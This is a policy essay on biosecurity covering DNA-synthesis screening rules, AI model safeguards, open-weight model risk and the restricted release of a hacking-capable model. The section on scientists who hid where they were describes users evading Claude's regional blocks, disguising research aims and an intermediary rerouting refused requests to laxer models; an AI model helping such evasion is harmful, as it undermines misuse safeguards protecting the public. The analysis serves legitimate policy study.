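| British screening guidance, 2024 | Suppliers and users | No |
| China's Biosecurity Law, 2021 | Buyers of listed equipment and biological agents, among others | Yes, but it sets no explicit duty to screen DNA orders |
| Industry consortium's protocol | Member companies | Only as a condition of membership |

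The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which encouraged suppliers to adopt screening that others could verify. But researchers with federal life-science money could buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal preparedness agency ASPR.

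That requirement had barely taken effect when President Trump, on 5 May 2025, ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out fifteen months after the deadline he set. In the meantime, companies had to prepare for a stricter standard that the old framework scheduled for 13 October 2026. This standard would require them to look for dangerous functions as well as resemblance to listed pathogens. Eleven days before that date, the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to do this (Ram 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

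The new U.S. policy, released on 5 November 2026, requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

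This improves on the 2024 framework, which let suppliers vouch for themselves. The new policy's main weakness is that it binds only buyers with federal funding. A private company or a wealthy individual can buy from an uncertified supplier without breaking the policy, and a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for certification. The policy therefore doesn't cover an attacker who uses his own money, though he would still be screened if his supplier screens everybody. A later president could also change the policy without Congress's approval.

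*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news story based on a report in *Science*, gives several American specialists' views on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but isn't sure NIST will get the money for all the work it has to do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he objects that some of its wording is vague and that it exempts orders below a minimum length. He hopes suppliers will apply the checks to all their customers anyway. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering a whole genome.

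Congress could pass a law that covers private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 January 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write the regulations. Suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers' identities and submit to audits, with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge this bill with a similar one in the House and pass the combined bill early in the term that begins in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress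 ends.

Leading companies support mandatory screening, so industry opposition isn't the obstacle. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, together with Nobel laureates and the leaders of American DNA companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter. The DNA companies have a financial interest in such a law, since it would impose their own costs on cheaper competitors. That doesn't make them wrong, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself, among the risks.

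The European proposal goes further than the American policy because it applies regardless of who pays for the research. Suppliers would have to verify who their customers are and why they need products that could be misused, according to *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026) by IQVIA, a health data company. The European Commission argues that the current situation, in which some countries have their own rules and others have none, raises costs, makes competition unfair and weakens prevention. As a regulation, the proposal would apply directly in all 27 member states if the European Parliament and the national governments agree on it.

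Even if America and Europe both pass laws, a buyer could look for a supplier elsewhere. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread through trade, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* makes the same case about Chinese suppliers. This should work on large exporters, but a small company that sells only to its neighbours has no American sales to lose. RAND warns that several of the measures it recommends against biological attacks lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

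### What it costs honest customers

Nearly everybody who orders DNA is harmless, so nearly every alarm is false. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 per cent of them, and each flagged order takes an hour to review. The reviews would take 1,000 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. Even if one flagged order came from an attacker, the other 999 would be false alarms. A looser filter would save time but miss more dangerous orders, and a reviewer who has cleared several hundred harmless orders in a row may check the next one less carefully.

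Delays matter to a laboratory waiting for one piece of DNA to continue an experiment. The burden also falls unevenly. A large university can easily prove its identity, but a start-up, an amateur or a scientist in a country the supplier knows little about may struggle to show a good reason for the order. Even so, Esvelt expects the American policy to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers. IFP's strategy treats cheap and easy access for legitimate customers as a goal equal to the others, which is sensible, because researchers who find the checks unbearable will look for suppliers that don't check.

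Screening can also compromise customers' privacy. A DNA order can reveal what a drug company is working on years before it files a patent, and under the new American policy suppliers will keep records for eight years. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which may make honest researchers worry that their work will be misunderstood. The Senate bill would support methods for spotting suspicious patterns across several suppliers without exposing customers' private data. Without such methods, suppliers would have to show one another their orders, or each would see only part of what a customer buys.

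The 2024 framework relied mainly on public government lists of pathogens and toxins, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But a list of every sequence known to make an organism more harmful would itself be useful to an attacker. Keeping the list secret avoids this, but then outside scientists can't correct its mistakes, and customers may never learn why a company refused their order.

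Two free tools handle these problems differently. SecureDNA, which Esvelt helped to found, uses encryption to compare an order with a list of hazards without revealing the order to the service or the list to the customer. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization in Geneva, offers the Common Mechanism, open-source software that a company can run on its own computers. Orders needn't leave the company, and anyone can inspect the code for errors, including people with bad intentions. No law requires suppliers to use either tool. IBBIS also runs a consortium on screening standards because it worries that companies' methods will diverge.

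Free software still needs maintenance. The Hindustan Times article argues that software that passes a test today may not pass one next year, so somebody has to pay for regular updates and make sure suppliers install them. It suggests that India could provide this maintenance cheaply for laboratories in poorer countries. The idea is attractive because an expensive requirement would be most likely to fail where regulators have the least money to enforce it.

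### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. No outside company receives an order to screen, so that chokepoint is lost unless the machine has a built-in check.

The machines are spreading for good reasons. DNA Script, which makes one that produces short strands of DNA within hours, has announced agreements to distribute it in Latin America, South Korea and Japan, where researchers can wait a long time for deliveries from Europe or the United States. Scientists want the machines mainly so that they don't have to depend on distant suppliers, which worries people who want those suppliers to check orders.

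Regulators can move the check to the machine's manufacturer. The American policy requires new machines for federally funded laboratories to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. The European proposal also covers benchtop equipment, according to *EU Biotech Act*, by the law firm White & Case. This could improve on screening by DNA companies in one respect, since a government can supervise a handful of manufacturers more easily than many suppliers.

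But owners keep their machines for years after buying them. Gronvall notes that the American policy doesn't cover the many machines already in use, and that it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. Some laboratories can't keep their machines online to receive authorizations and updates, so the policy allows limited offline use on conditions that NIST must verify. Better offline screening might help. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a *Wired* report on Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its AI model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Someone other than the company should test this claim before regulators rely on it. The War on the Rocks article proposes export controls on the machines if countries don't set up their own screening.

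In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write that securing these machines is necessary for their strategy but that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has campaigned for DNA screening. They say that, because of technical advances in the past six months, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They want suppliers to screen shorter sequences and are starting a programme on other parts of the supply chain, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens. They also say they are willing to give screening a lower priority if it turns out to be less reliable than they hoped.

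## Safeguards on AI models, and copies without them

Someone who wants to make a virus needs advice as well as DNA, and AI models can now give a good deal of it. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can look at each request, ask who is making it and refuse it, much as a company that sells DNA can. A model that anyone can download is more like a benchtop synthesizer, because the request never reaches a company.

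### Layers of protection

Developers usually protect a model in several ways at once, so that a person who gets past one measure runs into the next.

The earliest safeguard comes before training, when a developer can remove from the training text any documents that would teach the model dangerous biology. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, say it is an open question how well this works, because much of the dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses. Making a trained model forget something costs less than retraining it on cleaner data, but researchers have shown that current methods are fragile.

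The other measures leave the knowledge in the model and control who can get at it. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request and answer and block those that look harmful. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the company can suspend and then ban the account, and in serious cases tell the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back. Scientists with a good reason to ask, such as university virologists, can apply for vetted access to answers that the public can't get.

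These safeguards all depend on securing the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers or an account that could be banned.

The developer that Clymer and colleagues imagine also pays people who report ways around its safeguards, and updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to fix these weaknesses. Such weaknesses are common, and testers working for governments and for the models' developers have bypassed the safeguards on leading models.

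Developers add stronger protections when a model reaches a set level of ability, or when they can't rule out that it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it two months later with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted as a precaution, without proof that their models could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

The concern has since widened from novices to experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in tests, the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the company aimed their safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Newer models can do more, and the company has tightened the rules. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that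 Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology questions that could serve good or bad ends. Such rules inevitably hinder a larger number of honest scientists than rules against recreating known weapons do.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to decide whether a safeguard's benefits justify its drawbacks. They begin with what they call the misuse chain. Someone gets the capabilities he needs, partly from AI, and misuses them. The misuse does harm, and society responds. A company or government can intervene at any of these points. Interventions against faked images, for example, include stopping a model from producing them, helping websites label them, and prosecuting the people who post them.

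Other things being equal, Anderljung and Hazell would rather step in late, because more is known by then. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone hired to test its security, and the developer often can't tell which. Restricting a capability is less targeted, and they think it makes most sense when later measures won't do enough, the harm would be very large, and the restriction can stop misuse without blocking much legitimate use.

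A man-made pandemic clearly meets the second condition, and it probably meets the first unless defences against outbreaks get much better. The third is a matter of numbers, for which they give a formula:

**misuse-use tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio**

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm a restriction prevents, divided by the share of that benefit it destroys. If the product of the two ratios is greater than one, the restriction does more good than harm.

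Suppose a model gets one dangerous biology question for every ten million harmless ones, and that a harmless answer is worth $1 to the person who asked. A classifier blocks 90 per cent of the dangerous questions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so its targetedness ratio is 90. For each dangerous question the model gets, the classifier blocks 100,000 harmless ones, which loses $100,000 of benefit. The classifier is still worth using if answering a dangerous question would do more than about $111,000 of harm on average. If the harm is a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion, an answer reaches that threshold by raising the chance of the pandemic by about one in nine million.

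This is why developers can justify crude filters against biological weapons that would be absurd for most other kinds of misuse. A fraudulent email does far less harm and is harder to pick out, since it may look like an ordinary marketing message. But the calculation depends on the value of a harmless answer. If some of the blocked questions come from people developing vaccines, $1 is much too low. At $100 an answer, each dangerous answer would have to raise the chance of a pandemic by about one in 90,000 to justify the filter. Nobody knows how much a dangerous answer actually raises that chance. Vetted access helps regardless, because it lets the most valuable users through and so raises the targetedness ratio.

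### From attempts to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues tackle a different question, which is how a developer could show that its safeguards are good enough. Their answer is a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a product stays below a stated level. The developer pays skilled testers to get dangerous answers out of the model and records how long it takes them. It then puts those times into an "uplift model", which turns them into an estimate of harm:

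**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

R is the expected harm in a year, a is the number of attempts, and D is the damage each success does. The function p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. An attempt counts only if a novice with less than $30,000 to spend works on it for more than two weeks.

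The developer calculates R for a world without its model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the uplift. The calculation counts safeguards as lost time. If a novice would need a month with an unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, with a protected one he would need a month plus the time it takes to get past the safeguards.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack, each success kills a million people, and safeguards triple the time an attacker needs.

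| How long the attacker keeps going | Share of attempts | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected model | With a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 9 months | 10% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.005% | 0.136% | 0.013% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 5,000 | 136,000 | 13,000 |

The last column repeats the figures from the column before it, moved down a row, because an attacker gets as far in three months with the protected model as in one month with the unprotected one. The unprotected model adds 131,000 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 8,000, so the safeguards remove about 94 per cent of the added harm. An attacker who is patient enough can still succeed, but most attackers in the example give up first.

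Because successful attacks are rare in the example, the chance of at least one in a year falls almost in proportion, from about 13 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

The model's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. If one person finds a general way round the safeguards and posts it online, every attacker can use it at once, and the expected deaths in the example start to climb from 13,000 a year back towards 136,000. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer respond within a month. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the danger line after such a discovery, because attacks take time, so a month was quick enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could do in a few days, and they leave that case unsolved.

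The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, though a helpful AI might encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is still generally better than no model. That seems fair, as long as nobody quotes its output as a measurement.

### What beginners managed in a laboratory

For a long time there was little evidence for any of these numbers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, found that studies of the subject were at an early stage and often speculative. Most studies with human participants tested whether AI helps people find information or write a plan, but someone with an excellent plan may still lack the laboratory skills to carry it out.

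Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory work itself. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, or about four weeks of full-time work. The participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which represent the core steps of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The others had only the internet.

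Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs that AI helped. People who had it did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every procedure. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others. From the combined results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Amodei's suggestion that models were doubling or tripling the chance of success by mid-2025 is at the top of that range or above it. In Sotos's formula, a factor of 1.4 would cut a median wait of 39 years to 28.

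Beginners seem to have had trouble getting good help from the models. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and which materials to order, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. People who used AI more were no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

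The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since both models and their users will improve.

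Nine of the 153 beginners finished the core tasks, more than half of them without AI. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did simplified tasks that they didn't have to combine, so none of them showed that they could make a dangerous virus. But the result suggests that a small share of untrained people can pick up the manual skills quite quickly.

### What forecasters expected

Most experts thought the AI group would do much better. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result before it came out. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent.

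The same people estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median answer fell from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent after they saw the result. It rose to 0.7 per cent when Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. These figures include laboratory accidents, so the risk of a deliberate attack must be lower.

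*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, shows how hard it is to infer a level of risk from a model's test scores. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, or about 14 per cent over a decade, if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

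Taken literally, that forecast implies a risk of 1.5 per cent a year now. The later panel, surveyed after the laboratory trial, estimated 0.2 per cent. Some of the gap may be because different people answered slightly different questions. The rest probably means that a written test was a poor guide to how much a model could help a beginner.

When the experts in the earlier survey imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, their median estimate rose to 1.25 per cent a year. It fell back to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed that developers of the most advanced models kept the parameters private and guarded against attempts to bypass the safeguards, and that the law in major economies required DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase in the estimate.

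That is encouraging, but the estimate covers both measures together, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from safeguards on AI. It also assumes that models are closed, but anyone can currently download some very capable models.

### Scientists who hid where they were

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of attempts to use a model for dangerous biology, and the people in it look nothing like the novices in the uplift model. In September 2026 it disclosed five cases from the previous nine months in which people had used Claude, or tried to, for research that could support biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) reports that some of the work concerned how viruses spread or escape the immune system, and some concerned toxins. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to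 use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users had got round the controls that block access to Claude in certain regions and had tried to disguise the purpose of their research.

They were working scientists, and Anthropic says it can't assert that they meant harm. The same research might help someone develop a vaccine. This is a serious problem for classifiers, because they can assess the content of a request but have little evidence of its purpose.

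The safeguards had mixed results. In one case, a classifier blocked a grant application linked to a military research institute. The request came through an intermediary service, which sent requests to other companies' models with looser rules when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities. In another case, classifiers kept a researcher away from the most capable models, so he exchanged thousands of messages with weaker ones, and Anthropic thinks he got only limited help. In a third, the classifiers didn't intervene, and a customer used Claude to prepare a whole grant application in about an hour.

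These accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check them because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. They do show that determined users will go to some trouble to reach the best models, which suggests that the models are useful to them.

Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, wants companies to let only trusted researchers use AI tools that can do biology at this level, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). Scientific qualifications alone would be a poor test of whom to trust, since these users were already scientists. Excluding whole countries, if it worked, would keep them out, but it would also keep out many harmless people. Anthropic reviewed a month of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts,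 most of them civilian.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A refusal protects people only if no other model of similar ability will answer the same question. AI safeguards are therefore a weakest-link problem, in which the least restrictive of the capable developers sets the level of protection for everyone. The intermediary that sent refused requests elsewhere was already exploiting this.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the problem much worse, because a user can retrain a copy until it stops refusing. Anderljung and Hazell note that removing a filter from a downloaded model is sometimes trivial. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people will keep their copies of the old one. A DNA company's failure to screen orders is easier to correct, because the company can start screening next year.

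In the worked example, a single release of an equally capable open-weight model gives every attacker the success rates of the unprotected model, however careful other developers are. Suppose ten developers can build such a model and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing it without adequate protection. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent.

The best closed models are still slightly ahead of the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026 on its index of general ability. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, puts the general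 gap at roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but cautions that the standard comparisons give an incomplete picture. None of these figures directly measures ability in biology.

If the lag in biology is similar, then once a closed model can give novices serious help, its safeguards will delay misuse by about half a year unless the developers of open-weight models hold back. Safeguards on closed models can't provide lasting protection, but the delay is still valuable. In the example, each half-year of protection prevents about 61,000 expected deaths, and other people can use the time to prepare.

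The models in the laboratory trial ran without classifiers, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a beginner would get from an unprotected copy of a mid-2025 model. It would have been reassuring about open-weight models of that standard, but the best models people can now download are well past it, because open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to seven months.

### Leaving the knowledge out

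Leaving dangerous information out of a model's training data is one safeguard that still works after the model is released. A user can retrain the model to stop refusing, but this won't help him much if the model never learned what he wants to know.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch, some of them on text from which they had filtered out material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted the researchers' attempts to teach them the missing material much better than models with other protections did, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it along with a question. The models were also small, at about seven billion parameters, and a much more capable one might be able to infer some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it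 had learned.

Some developers also filter the training data for specialized biological models, which learn from material such as DNA sequences. This protection may weaken as general AI systems improve. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, powerful AI agents could help more people retrain a biological model on the data its developers left out. Retraining used to require a machine learning specialist, but it might then require only someone who can instruct an agent.

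Filtering also limits honest users, because a scientist who downloads the model doesn't get the missing knowledge either. A developer could keep an unfiltered version on its own computers for vetted researchers and release only the filtered one. That would preserve most of the benefits of both, although the developer would have to train two models, or at least train one of them further.

### The case for open models

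Many people think open-weight models do more good than harm. A hospital can run one without sending its patients' records to another company. Researchers can take it apart to see how it works, users in poorer countries can adapt it cheaply, and no company or government can suddenly switch it off. If only a few firms controlled the most capable AI, they would have a great deal of power over everyone else. Anderljung and Hazell, who favour some restrictions, accept that cutting academics off from advanced models could leave society much less able to understand and criticize them. Clymer and colleagues also mention that open-weight models might offset their dangers by making society more resilient, though their safety case doesn't cover this argument.

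Defenders of open models often argue that in biology we should count only the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Someone who can't get help from a particular model still has textbooks, videos and every model already released. The trial supports this for mid-2025 models, since the internet group did about as well as the AI group. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a second one adds very little risk.

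This is a good argument for most releases. It fails for the first open-weight model that gives novices substantial help, and nobody can recognize that model without testing it. The test has to use a copy with its safeguards removed, because an attacker would use that version. A developer can still release the model after seeing the results, but can't take it back once it is released. So for biology, the sensible policy is probably to test first and release a filtered version if the results are bad.

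However, a careful developer can't make other developers follow that policy, and they work in several countries under different laws. Governments should therefore expect that copies of highly capable models without safeguards will exist, and that some people will get expert advice from them. Those people would still need materials, and a company that screens its DNA orders can turn them away whichever AI model advised them. The spread of open-weight models thus strengthens the case for requiring every supplier to screen orders.

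## Restricted release of AI hacking ability: using a delay to repair defences

A few months' delay helps only if somebody uses the time to repair defences. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use a delay this way with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to organizations that could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

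The plan relies on attackers and defenders looking for the same flaws in software. Once a program's makers have repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, nobody can exploit it. Whoever searches first therefore has an advantage, at least for a while.

### Who got the model, and why others didn't

Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) says that the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, so an attacker might no longer need the expertise that used to limit this work. In May, Anthropic said that no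 company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to check their own systems and open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered these organizations up to $100 million of free use, after which they would have to pay, and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

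Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join the project, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced this list of partners with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now offers the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, for vetted organizations, and as Fable 5.2, which is more widely available and has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Restricted access began as a temporary measure for one model and is now a standing arrangement for each new one.

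### How long the lead lasted

The best independent evidence on the model's ability comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. It tests models on simulated company networks, including one called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

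These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with some access to them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports AISI's April finding that the model couldn't reliably carry out attacks on well-protected networks by itself.

OpenAI caught up within weeks. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced the restriction, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already available to everyone. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had already ended its lead.

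Some people doubt there was much of a lead to begin with. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's results count against him for the models available on 7 April, since the best older one passed only 52.4 per cent of the expert tasks. But completing set tasks isn't the same as searching real software, and Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to settle the question.

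GPT-5.5 still has its developer's safeguards, and attackers who want to avoid them need an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a closed model from February on separate tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers, and the models were cheaper to run than closed ones.

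If open-weight models lagged behind Mythos Preview by the same amount, one would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against this inference because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. The Decoder reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 later set a new record for open-weight models but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test. The lag behind Mythos Preview may therefore have been longer than seven months.

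### The adaptation buffer

AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a delay an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She means the limited period in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. She writes that developers can lengthen this period by delaying the wide release of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before the first model has it.

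For software, preparation mainly means installing repairs. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the latest figures from the yearly report on security breaches by Verizon, an American company. The median time from detecting a flaw to fully patching it was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The American government keeps a list of flaws that attackers already use, and the 13,000 organizations in the data had completely fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent. AI doesn't explain the decline, because the data come from before attackers began using it widely to find flaws.

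| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5's evaluation | 23 days |
| Lag of leading open-weight models on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Average time to write a repair for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks |
| Median time for an organization to install a repair fully | 43 days |

For flaws that do get repaired, two weeks to write the repair and 43 days to install it add up to about eight weeks. Even a four-month buffer would leave another two months to find the flaw, check it and tell the people who maintain the software. But nobody is known to have written a repair for most of the flaws Anthropic has reported in open-source software.

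### Where the repairs got stuck

In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the most important software. The partners' results are mostly secret, because publishing a flaw before users have installed the repair would help attackers. However, Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for open-source software. A post on a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), recorded the figures for May, which allows a comparison.

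| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a repair | 6% | 12% |
| Still without one | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. By the second date, almost seven months after Glasswing launched, seven in eight of the reported flaws still had no known repair. That interval is the long end of AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag. About 32,000 more possible flaws were awaiting review by outside experts or had gone to maintainers without it.

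The count makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, some reports are false alarms, and some real flaws are not worth fixing. Patrick Garrity (2026), who works for a security company, compared severity ratings after about five months in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Garrity also found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed list when its headline figure was 421. A backlog of minor bugs would matter much less than a backlog of critical ones, and it is hard to tell from the public data which this is.

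Whatever the exact number, there are too few people to handle the reports. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that such backlogs have forced some programmes that accept bug reports to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

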